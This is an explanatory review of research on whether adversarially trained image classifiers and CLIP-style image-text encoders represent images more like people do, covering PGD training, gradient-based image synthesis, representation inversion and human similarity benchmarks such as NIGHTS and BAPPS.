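# Does adversarial robustness make language and multimodal models' representations more human-aligned?

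## What was found in image classifiers, and what "human-aligned" can mean

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's resistance to small input changes that an attacker has chosen to alter its output. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, neural networks that take in the pixels of a picture and return a score for each category on a fixed list. A change too slight for a person to notice can make such a network label a dog as an airplane. Researchers developed training methods against these changes mainly for security. In 2018 and 2019, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that the resistant networks also had features and gradients that looked more meaningful to people. Whether this side effect also appears in networks for speech, text or captioned pictures is a separate question, and the answer depends on how "meaningful to people" is defined.

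### Adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimisation, that changes a model's output although people would judge the input essentially the same. Defending against such changes requires defining "small". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a threat model as the set *S* of perturbations allowed for each input *x*. For images, *S* commonly allows each pixel to change by at most ε, for example 4/255 of the range from black to white. Another option is to limit the Euclidean length of the whole change.

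Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that keep the average loss low, where the loss *L* measures how wrong the output is for input *x* with correct label *y*. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even on the worst allowed version of each input:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the network in its present state, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This method uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel grew brighter. Under a per-pixel limit ε, a round of training goes like this:

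1. Start from a random point within the allowed range around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit (the "projection").
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image under its original label.

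In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The "descent" in projected gradient descent (PGD) is descent on the negative of the loss. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that a network that withstands PGD will withstand other attacks that rely on gradients. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, was only 46% accurate under this kind of attack.

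Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives one reason, using an artificial example in which one feature of the input agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each only weakly related to the label. A standard classifier combines the weak features and exceeds 99% accuracy. An attacker who can shift every feature slightly can make all the weak ones indicate the wrong label at once, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to below 1%. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the single strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. So adversarial training changes which features a model uses, and the hope is that the ones it keeps are closer to those people use.

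### Readable gradients, image synthesis and inversion

Tsipras and colleagues looked for signs of this in real networks by displaying the gradient of the loss as a picture, only clipped and rescaled. The picture looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other parts of the object that matter to a viewer for adversarially trained ones. They then used PGD to change images much more than in training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they trained against changes of Euclidean length 1 and then allowed a length of 40. Images altered using a robust network took on features of a different class and could often pass for members of it, while those altered using a standard network looked like noisy copies of the originals. They attributed this to adversarial training, which makes a network ignore small pixel changes as people do and so gives it an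 invariance shared with human vision. They described the gradient experiments as "only exploratory", and no participants rated the pictures.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same procedure to generate and edit images. They drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to a class, then used PGD to raise the robust classifier's score for that class until a picture of it emerged. With small variations, the method filled in missing regions and changed horses into zebras. On the Inception Score, which rewards images that another network classifies confidently, the ImageNet samples scored 259.0 against 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones statistically, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where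 lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that their samples are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks as well, and so may inflate the Inception Score. A network's score is therefore a poor substitute for human judgment of these images.

The test that bears most directly on representations comes from Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They define the representation *R*(*x*) of an image as the activations in the layer just before the output. They pick a source image *x*₁ and an unrelated target image *x*₂, and alter the source until its representation matches that of the target:

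$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

This method, called representation inversion, searches for an input whose representation at that layer matches the target's. In a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, the search succeeds with almost no change to the source image. The result still looks like the source, say a dog, but its representation is nearly that of the target, say a crab. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the result resembles the target in its main features, whichever source the search starts from, even random noise. This was also true for targets from classes absent from the training data.

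This could be seen as merely restating robustness, since a robust network is trained to resist small changes. Engstrom and colleagues checked by limiting how much the source image could be changed. The robust network's representation stayed well away from the target's until the limit was far larger than the perturbations used in training, which had a Euclidean length of 3. They measured this distance, but they left readers to judge the resemblance from sample images and tested no human participants. A 2020 survey, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, noted that claims of human alignment for robust vision models rested mostly on such visualisations.

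Researchers still build on the finding in 2026. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use the features of robust networks to measure the distance between images, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier's gradients to guide image generation. However, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that robustness only partly aligns networks with human perception. The set of images a network confidently assigns to a class has fewer dimensions in more robust networks, but even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks it has about 250 effective dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class.

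In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) synthesised 1,008 images, each of which made two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree, and had 60 participants choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, since exactly one classifier in each pair can match any given choice, but the experiment also showed that none of the four did better than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

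### Four measures of human alignment

Here, a representation is human-aligned if it agrees with people on some stated measure, whether or not the model has good values. Four measures recur in the literature, and researchers often use the same word for all of them.

Tsipras and colleagues began with readable gradients as their measure of human alignment. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) train classifiers directly to have readable gradients and find that this makes them more robust, so in images robustness and readable gradients each promote the other. A person looking at the picture, or an automatic substitute, usually judges whether the gradients are readable.

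Similarity judgements are easier to score. In two of the tasks that *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) draws on, participants pick the odd one out of three images or arrange objects on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. In a two-alternative forced choice, participants say which of two items is more like a reference. Researchers compute a model's answers from the distances between its embeddings, the vectors that represent the items, and score the model by how often or how closely its answers match the participants'.

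To test whether people recognize inputs that a model treats as equal, the experimenter makes an input whose activations in the model match those of a natural input, by inversion or as a "model metamer", and then asks people what it is. If they cannot say, the model has equated two inputs that people distinguish.

Human preferences are judgments about which of two responses is better. They matter for reward models, which score language models' outputs. These judgments involve truth, helpfulness and taste as much as perception.

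Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another, because each tests a different part of a model's behaviour. A gradient describes a model's behaviour only very close to a single input, and it need not reflect how a standard classifier reaches its decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021, as *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* recounts, that one can alter such a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. Similarity tests normally use natural images, so a high score does not show how the model treats the strange synthetic inputs that inversion can find. Nor does passing the inversion test guarantee a high similarity score. A "representation" that simply stored the pixels would pass the inversion test perfectly, since only the target itself would match, but distance between pixel values is, as Zaher and colleagues stress, a poor proxy for similarity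 as people see it. A model could also pass all three perceptual tests and have no means of ranking a true answer above a false one.

There is also evidence that models' scores on different measures are only weakly related in practice. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of likeness to human or animal vision and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. In a smaller set of 42 models, agreement with maps of where people look in an image did not correlate significantly with any other measure, including the odd-one-out task, though with so few models and a strict correction for multiple tests, the analysis could have missed moderate correlations. The paper did not include readable gradients or preferences, so the case that those two differ from the other measures rests on the arguments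 above.

### Pictures and captions in one space

Several of the models are image-text encoders rather than classifiers or language models, and most of these descend from CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. It scales each vector to length 1, so the dot product *u*·*v* of an image vector *u* and a text vector *v* is the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of *N* pairs, training computes all *N*² similarities and raises those of true pairs relative to mismatched ones; *DiffCLIP* (2025) gives the formulas. CLIP can then classify a picture without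 further training by embedding a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a cat", and picking the caption with the highest similarity to the picture.

Standard CLIP models have the same weakness as standard classifiers. Salvatore and colleagues report that a natural picture has a similarity of only about 0.3 with a vague caption that fits it, while white noise reaches about 0.25. When they optimised images to exceed 0.6 for a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom", the images looked like noise.

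### What would count as an extension

The finding extends to a new kind of model if a robust model of that kind agrees with people better than its standard counterpart on a measure based on human judgement. Reznik and colleagues tested only robust classifiers, so their results show how far these remain from people but not whether adversarial training brought them closer. Earlier work by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), which they cite, compared robust and standard classifiers on small images, and people tended to agree more with the robust one.

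Ideally the two models share an architecture and training data and differ only in the robust training. Even then they will usually differ in accuracy, which could itself change their agreement with humans. The ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues, for example, fell from 76.1% to 57.9% on ImageNet when they made it robust. The strength of the robust training also matters. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that the perceptual quality of gradients rises with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declines, so a failure at one strength does not rule out success at another.

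## Gradients of a robust image-text encoder: CLIPAG

*CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) tested whether images optimised to match a caption still look like noise after CLIP's image encoder has been adversarially trained. The name stands for CLIP with perceptually aligned gradients, the usual term for input gradients that look meaningful to people. A classifier has one input gradient for each of its classes, but CLIP has one for any caption, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make the image match that caption better.

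### Training the image encoder

Ganz and Elad began with a pretrained CLIP model whose image encoder, ViT-B/32, has 88 million parameters and processes a picture in square patches. They adapted adversarial training to pairs of an image *x* and its caption *t*. With *f*ᵢ for the image encoder, *f*ₜ for the text encoder and θ for the image encoder's weights, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,t)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le 1.5}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_t(t)\big)\Big]$$

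The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ that moves the picture's vector as far as possible from its caption's vector. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to move the two vectors closer again. Because CLIP trains on batches, each update also lowers the similarity between the perturbed picture and the batch's other captions.

PGD searches for the perturbation in five steps. The perturbation's Euclidean length can be at most 1.5, half of what Engstrom and colleagues allowed for their ResNet-50. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is an average change of about 1/255. Ganz and Elad chose a low limit because they wanted readable gradients rather than security, and earlier work on classifiers had found such gradients even at low limits. A stronger attack would also have forced larger changes to the weights, which could have erased what CLIP had learned in its original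 training.

The training data were three collections of captioned web images (SBU, CC3M and CC12M) and about 4% of a fourth, LAION-400M. The text encoder stayed frozen, which saved computation and gave the image encoder a fixed target.

Ganz and Elad then displayed the gradient of the similarity between a picture and a caption for photographs and cartoons. CLIPAG's gradients showed structure related to the caption, while standard CLIP's were meaningless, with a blocky pattern left by the patches. They also tried randomised smoothing, which averages the model's output over many noisy copies of the picture without changing the weights. This removed much of the blockiness and made the gradient somewhat more readable, though less so than adversarial training did. This evidence consists of sample pictures that no participants rated.

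### From a caption to a picture

CLIPAG can turn a caption into a picture without any trained image generator:

1. Shrink the photographs of a small collection with 200 classes to 16 by 16 pixels and fit a normal distribution to each class. Draw random samples from every class. They look like coloured blobs.
2. Enlarge the samples to 224 by 224 pixels and keep the one whose CLIP vector is most similar to the caption's.
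3. Copy this image several times, and crop and distort each copy at random. The results are called augmented views.
4. Embed every view with CLIPAG and compute its cosine similarity with the caption.
5. Compute the gradient of these similarities with respect to the pixels of the original image, and change the pixels in the direction that raises them.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the image has gone through 1,000 updates.

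If *A*ⱼ is the random distortion that produces view *j* out of *n*, the direction in step 5 is

$$g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x\cos\big(f_i(A_j(x)),\,f_t(t)\big)$$

Averaging across the views favours shapes that still match the caption after cropping and distortion, because their effects add up. A fine pattern that raises the similarity only in one exact position tends to cancel out.

Starting from random noise instead of a blob also gave meaningful pictures. Many of the results looked like cartoons, and some contained part of the caption as text, such as something close to the word "fiesta".

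Ganz and Elad used CLIPAG to generate 30,000 pictures for captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Its Inception Score, where higher is better, was 18.7, slightly above the 17.9 of DALL-E, a generator with about 80 times as many parameters. On the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, CLIPAG scored 42.3, against 27.5 for DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE, another generator. Ganz and Elad suspected that CLIPAG's colourful, artistic style caused its worse FID. They did not report scores for standard CLIP in the same procedure, so it is hard to tell from these results what robustness contributed.

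### CLIPAG in place of standard CLIP

A better test is to replace standard CLIP with CLIPAG in programs that other researchers built around CLIP, and to change nothing else. The most thorough comparison used CLIPDraw, which draws with smooth curves and adjusts them until the drawing has a high CLIP similarity score with a caption. CLIPDraw normally uses augmented views of the drawing, because without them its drawings tend to score well but be unrecognisable to people. Ganz and Elad ran it with and without these views on 100 artistic prompts written by ChatGPT.

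All the scores were computed automatically. A network trained on human ratings of other images predicted how attractive each drawing was on a scale from 1 to 10. Two other CLIP models, which had not guided the drawing, matched each drawing to the most similar of the 100 prompts, and the score is how often the match was correct.

| Model guiding CLIPDraw | Augmented views | Predicted attractiveness | Right prompt picked (ConvNeXt) | Right prompt picked (ViT-H/14) |
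|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | no | 3.70 | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | no | 3.98 | 19% | 32% |
| Standard CLIP | yes | 4.14 | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | yes | 4.31 | 52% | 72% |

Ganz and Elad also report a "preference" rate for CLIPAG of 78% without augmented views and 66% with them. These are the shares of prompts on which the attractiveness network, rather than a person, scored CLIPAG's drawing higher.

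CLIPAG brought a small gain in VQGAN+CLIP, which steers a trained image generator. For 100 MS-COCO captions, the average similarity between picture and caption rose from 33.4 to 34.3 (cosine similarity times 100), measured by another standard CLIP model. Ganz and Elad point out that this model probably has more in common with standard CLIP than with CLIPAG, so the measure may be biased against CLIPAG. Their own pixel procedure reached 36.8 on the same captions, but it works by raising a very similar quantity. Its FID also shows that a picture can match its caption closely and still look unrealistic.

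CLIPStyler repaints a photograph in a style described in words, training an extra network for each photograph. When Ganz and Elad removed that network, the method failed with standard CLIP but still produced a recognisable restyling with CLIPAG. The only evidence for this comparison is example images.

### Energy-based CLIP

A year later, Ganz and Elad (2024) wrote in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* that images from their own method, CLIPAG, are often unrealistic and depend heavily on augmented views. This dependence suggests that the gradient from a single view does not carry enough information. To measure the dependence, they trained a larger CLIPAG with a convolutional image encoder, ConvNeXt-Large. Its FID on MS-COCO captions was 47.6 with augmented views and 82.0 without them.

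Their remedy, CLIP-JEM, treats the similarity between an image *I* and a text *T* as a statement about how probable the pair is:

$$p_\theta(I,T)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_i(I),f_t(T))\big)}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The energy is the negative of the similarity, so a likely pair has low energy. Adversarial training alone never penalises the encoder for giving a high similarity to an ugly or meaningless image. CLIP-JEM adds such a penalty. During training, the current encoder generates images by starting from random noise and following its gradient towards a caption for 50 steps. A second loss trains the encoder to give the caption a higher similarity with the real photograph than with these generated images. CLIP-JEM keeps the adversarial loss, raises the limit on perturbations to 3, and again freezes the text encoder.

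With the same ConvNeXt-Large encoder, CLIP-JEM reached an FID of 26.7 without augmented views, and a larger version reached 23.4. CLIP-JEM's images matched their captions less closely, scoring 31.7 on the automatic measure, compared with 33.4 for CLIPAG with augmented views. Ganz and Elad explain these results by saying that the views produce images that fit the text very closely but look unreal.

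CLIP-JEM's image-text similarity scores also resisted attacks. Standard CLIP gave an average score of 0.303 to pictures that a good editing program had made to fit a text, and 0.203 to random noise. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 2/255 to lower the pictures' scores and raise the noise's. Afterwards, standard CLIP scored the noise higher, at 0.304 against 0.205 for the pictures, while CLIP-JEM still scored the pictures higher, at 0.195 against 0.096.

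In short training runs, Ganz and Elad compared the adversarial and energy losses by looking at pictures for 16 captions. The energy loss alone produced no meaningful pictures, the adversarial loss alone produced meaningful but unrealistic ones, and only the combination produced realistic ones. This suggests that adversarial training makes the gradient readable and the energy loss makes the pictures realistic, although the energy loss might work alone with longer training.

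The architecture mattered as well. CLIP-JEM with ViT-B/32 had an FID of 68.3, and with a ConvNeXt of similar size 34.8. Ganz and Elad suspect that convolutional networks have a better built-in bias towards natural images. The original CLIPAG, also a ViT-B/32, had scored 42.3 with the help of augmented views and 1,000 updates, so on that architecture the new loss did not clearly make up for losing the views. (The two papers may not have computed the FID in exactly the same way.)

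A generative loss can also bring a network closer to people without adversarial training. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on varying mixtures of a classification loss and an energy loss, keeping the architecture and data fixed. They compared the networks with human data on six benchmarks, including similarity judgements, judgements of how glossy a surface looks and the image regions people use to recognise an object. On all six, a network trained on a mixture agreed better with people than one trained on either loss alone. These networks had no text encoder, but the result means that whatever is human-like about CLIP-JEM may come partly from its generative loss and not only from its robustness.

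### Robustness, or averaging and parameterisation?

Because CLIPAG depends on augmented views, readable pictures might come from averaging over views, or from restrictions on what the optimised image can look like. If so, a standard encoder might produce them too. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes a search that starts from random noise and looks for an image that matches a prompt, applying random geometric distortions, colour changes and noise at every step. These changes are used because a real picture of a bird remains a picture of a bird after them.

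Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, took the idea further and made recognisable pictures of volcanoes, city streets and national flags from standard CLIP models. They did not optimise pixels directly. Instead they wrote the image as a sum of components *P*ᵣ at many resolutions *r*, from a single coloured pixel up to the full 224 by 224:

$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

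The tanh function only keeps the pixel values within the valid range. Gradient ascent on the similarity with the caption changes all the components at once. Any image is still reachable in principle, because the finest component has a value for every pixel, but the optimisation follows a different path to it. By the chain rule, the gradient for a coarse component is the sum of the pixel gradients over a large area, apart from a weighting due to tanh. Noise that alternates between neighbouring pixels cancels in that sum, whereas broad areas of light, dark and colour accumulate. Fort and Whitaker also shifted the image randomly by up to 56 pixels, added noise, averaged over three CLIP models and ran 100 steps.

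They used one example to show what each ingredient contributed. Optimising the pixels directly produced a noise-like pattern. Using shifts, noise and the three models together produced some structure but no coherent picture, and adding the components at different resolutions produced a recognisable picture. Quality varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models worked badly for no reason they could find. They reported neither human ratings nor an FID, and they did not try a robust encoder.

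This disproves one explanation of CLIPAG's success, that adversarial training supplies visual knowledge standard CLIP lacks. Standard CLIP already has the knowledge needed to draw what a caption describes, and a suitable search can bring it out. However, the same experiment confirms that standard CLIP's plain pixel gradient leads to noise, and Ganz and Elad reported that this gradient is more readable in CLIPAG.

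The CLIPDraw results help to separate the explanations, because both models drew with the same curves, each with and without augmented views. Adding the views to standard CLIP helped more than replacing it with CLIPAG. On the ViT-H/14 measure, the views raised the share of drawings matched to the right prompt from 1% to 70%, while CLIPAG without views reached 32%. The order was the same on the other two measures. Robustness also had an effect of its own, since CLIPAG was far ahead of standard CLIP without the views and still led on every measure with them, though a lead of 72% to 70% is only two drawings out of 100.

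The two explanations also overlap. Averaging a model's gradients over many distorted views gives the gradient of a different model, whose score is the average over those views. Randomised smoothing produces such a model, with noise as the distortion, and researchers count it among the methods that make a classifier robust. A standard CLIP averaged over views may therefore be harder to fool than the same CLIP on its own. In line with this, Fort and Whitaker mention early signs that attacks on a strong multi-resolution classifier often change the image in ways people can interpret.

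So robustness is not necessary for making readable pictures from captions, and a good picture made with augmented views is weak evidence about the encoder. The evidence supports the narrower claim that adversarial training makes the gradient of a single, undistorted view more readable. CLIP-JEM's results without augmented views support this in part, but its training included the same kind of ascent from noise that it later uses to make pictures.

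### The gradient is on the pixels

In every experiment above, the text encoder turns the caption into a vector once, and that fixed vector determines the direction in which the image should move. The studies took derivatives with respect to the pixels, and nobody in them computed how the similarity would change if a word of the caption changed. Fort and Whitaker also used a reference image's vector as the target instead of a caption's, and the same procedure produced pictures resembling that image. CLIPAG is therefore a result about a robust image encoder with text as its label, and it does not show that CLIP's text encoder has meaningful gradients.

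A better image gradient also cannot restore distinctions missing from the caption's vector. On a benchmark of complicated prompts, the largest CLIP-JEM beat the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 on average (0.400 against 0.368) but scored lower on prompts about spatial relations between objects (0.084 against 0.134). Ganz and Elad attribute the lower score to CLIP's known difficulty with such relations.

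The same limit applies to *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which compared 38 classifiers, image-text encoders and large vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues reduced each test image and its input gradient to maps of edges and measured how well the two maps matched. On average, this match and resistance to attack ranked 83.7% of pairs of models in the same order, where guessing would give 50%. The link between robustness and structured gradients therefore seems to extend well beyond CLIPAG. But the measure involves no human judgement, and a gradient that traced every outline in the picture would score well even if it had nothing to do with the text. For the question-answering models, too, Wang and colleagues held the question and answer fixed and took the gradient with respect to the pixels.

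## Robust image encoders as measures of perceived similarity

No participants judged the pictures made with CLIPAG, so those pictures could not show whether a robust image-text encoder agrees with people better than a standard one. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested this against human choices. They used CLIP image encoders as perceptual metrics, which measure how alike two images look to people, and compared standard encoders with adversarially trained versions of them.

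### Two-alternative forced choice

The human choices come from two-alternative forced choices (2AFC), in which people pick whichever of two candidate images is more like a reference. As the model's answer, Croce and colleagues take the candidate whose vector has the higher cosine similarity with the reference's vector. With *f*ᵢ again for the image encoder, the answer is

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{k\in\{1,2\}}\cos\big(f_i(x_k),\,f_i(x_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

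The score is the percentage of answers that match the participants' choices, so guessing would give 50%. It depends only on which of the two similarities is higher, so rating every pair of images as more alike wouldn't raise an encoder's score.

An invented example shows how adversarial training could change a model's answer about which of two images is more similar to a reference. Suppose an encoder represents each image by three numbers, and that the reference is (2, 1, 2), image A is (1, 2, 2) and image B is (2, −1, 2). All three vectors have length 3, so the cosine similarity with the reference is 8/9, or 0.89, for A and 7/9, or 0.78, for B, and the model's answer is A. If participants chose B, the model gets no point. Now suppose that the second number responds mainly to faint pixel patterns that people do not notice, and that adversarial training shrinks it to zero for every image.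 The similarities become 0.95 for A and 1 for B, so the answer becomes B. The encoder now agrees with participants without having learned anything new about the images, because the misleading number no longer affects the similarities.

Croce and colleagues took their comparisons from two datasets, NIGHTS and BAPPS. NIGHTS contains high-resolution synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, perspective, foreground colour, and the number and shape of objects. BAPPS contains 64-by-64-pixel patches of real photographs, and participants compare two distorted versions of a patch with the original. NIGHTS therefore mostly concerns the content and layout of an image, while BAPPS mostly concerns how badly a distortion has damaged it.

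### TeCoA and FARE

The robust encoders come from two existing methods. Both fine-tune a pretrained CLIP image encoder on ImageNet and leave the text encoder unchanged.

Mao and colleagues proposed TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2023. It uses CLIP as an ImageNet classifier, with one caption *t*ₖ for each of *K* classes. If *s*ₖ(*x*) is the cosine similarity between the image *x* and caption *t*ₖ, the loss for an image of class *y* is

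$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}(x,y)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{\exp\big(s_y(x+\delta)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(s_k(x+\delta)\big)}$$

This is the usual adversarial training of a classifier, with similarities to captions as the class scores. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses. Training uses only the captions of ImageNet's classes, so it can badly distort how images relate to other text. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so the lengths can drift during training, which harms any later system that uses the vectors at their original lengths.

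Schlarmann and colleagues designed their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), to avoid both problems. FARE, which researchers later adapted to text encoders, needs neither labels nor captions:

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert f_i(x+\delta)-f_i^{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here *f*ᵢ with the superscript "orig" is the original encoder, which stays fixed during fine-tuning. Minimizing the loss trains the new encoder to map a perturbed image to the vector that the original encoder produced for the clean image. Since δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation, a low loss also means that clean images keep roughly their old vectors.

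Keeping the image vectors in place preserves their relation to text as well. For an image with old vector *a* and new vector *b*, and any text vector *u*, Schlarmann and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\cos(b,u)-\cos(a,u)\big|\;\le\;\min\Big(\frac{2}{\lVert a\rVert_2},\frac{2}{\lVert b\rVert_2}\Big)\,\lVert b-a\rVert_2$$

The proof scales both vectors to length 1. The difference between the cosines cannot exceed the distance between the scaled vectors, and the triangle inequality bounds that distance by the right-hand side. The bound holds for any caption, even though FARE trains without captions.

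Croce and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder for two passes over ImageNet, allowing each pixel to change by up to 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that such fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training.

### Agreement with people before and after robust training

Croce and colleagues first used the encoders "zero-shot", without training them on similarity judgements. They also applied FARE to DINO, an image encoder trained only on images. DINO has no text encoder, so TeCoA cannot be used on it. In the table, "attacked" means that the attack could change each pixel of the reference image by up to 4/255.

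| Encoder | Robust training | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | none | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| | FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| | TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | none | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| | FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| | TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% | 74.1% | 29.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | none | 81.7% | 0.0% | 65.6% | 0.1% |
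| | FARE | 87.2% | 65.4% | 73.2% | 14.2% |
| | TeCoA | 89.1% | 74.9% | 74.0% | 21.5% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | none | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| | FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

Every robust encoder agreed with people more often than its standard counterpart on unattacked images from both datasets. This is the clearest evidence so far that the image-classifier finding extends to image-text encoders, because the measure is human judgement and each pair of encoders shares an architecture and original training. On NIGHTS, ConvNeXt-B with FARE matched people's answers 34 more times per 1,000 than the standard version.

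The gains varied widely. DINO, already the best standard encoder in the table on NIGHTS, gained only 0.7 points there, and the paper gives no error margins to show whether this difference is reliable. DINOv2, a newer version, started lower and rose from 85.7% to 88.4%. On BAPPS, the gain depended on the type of distortion. With FARE, ConvNeXt-B rose from 60.0% to 70.5% on the colour part and from 55.3% to 64.8% on the deblurring part, but only from 78.5% to 79.3% on traditional distortions.

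Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that a tiny pixel change can alter, leaving features more closely related to the picture's meaning. They also cite earlier findings that robust models rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do. Both explanations are hypotheses, and the paper does not establish exactly what makes robust encoders good at this task.

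### Could the extra training explain the gain?

The robust encoders received two further passes over ImageNet that the standard ones did not. Croce and colleagues do not report results for a natural control, an encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet in the same way but without attacks. This omission matters more for one of the two methods than for the other.

For FARE, the control is almost identical to the standard encoder. If ε is zero, the FARE loss compares the encoder's output with the original encoder's output on the same image. The loss and its gradient both start at zero, so training would change nothing apart from slight weight decay. FARE's gain must therefore come from the perturbations, but not necessarily from the search for the worst perturbation. Random noise of the same size might produce part of the gain, but the paper does not test this.

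The missing control matters for TeCoA because TeCoA without attacks is ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels, which can change an encoder a lot. When Schlarmann and colleagues ran TeCoA on ViT-L/14 with a weaker limit of 2/255, ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, so the labels had an effect of their own. The TeCoA encoders' higher NIGHTS scores could partly reflect what they learned from labels. Familiarity with ImageNet's classes alone cannot explain those scores, because ConvNeXt-B also improved on NIGHTS images from outside those classes, from 86.1% to 89.3% with FARE and to 91.4% with TeCoA.

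### Agreement under attack

An attacker can try to change the outcome of a comparison by perturbing the reference image, which affects its similarity to both of the other images. Croce and colleagues searched for such perturbations with 100 steps of APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The attack reduced the scores of standard encoders to almost zero, far below chance, so the attacker could choose the answer in practically every comparison. Robust ConvNeXt-B encoders still scored 74.3% (FARE) and 81.9% (TeCoA) on NIGHTS. They scored 66.1% and 78.5%, respectively, against an attack that limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, a type of attack not used in their training.

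A weak attack can make a defence look strong. To check for this, Croce and colleagues increased the number of attack steps to 1,000 for the FARE encoder, and its score stayed at 74.3%. They also tried an attack that does not use gradients, which found no further successful perturbations.

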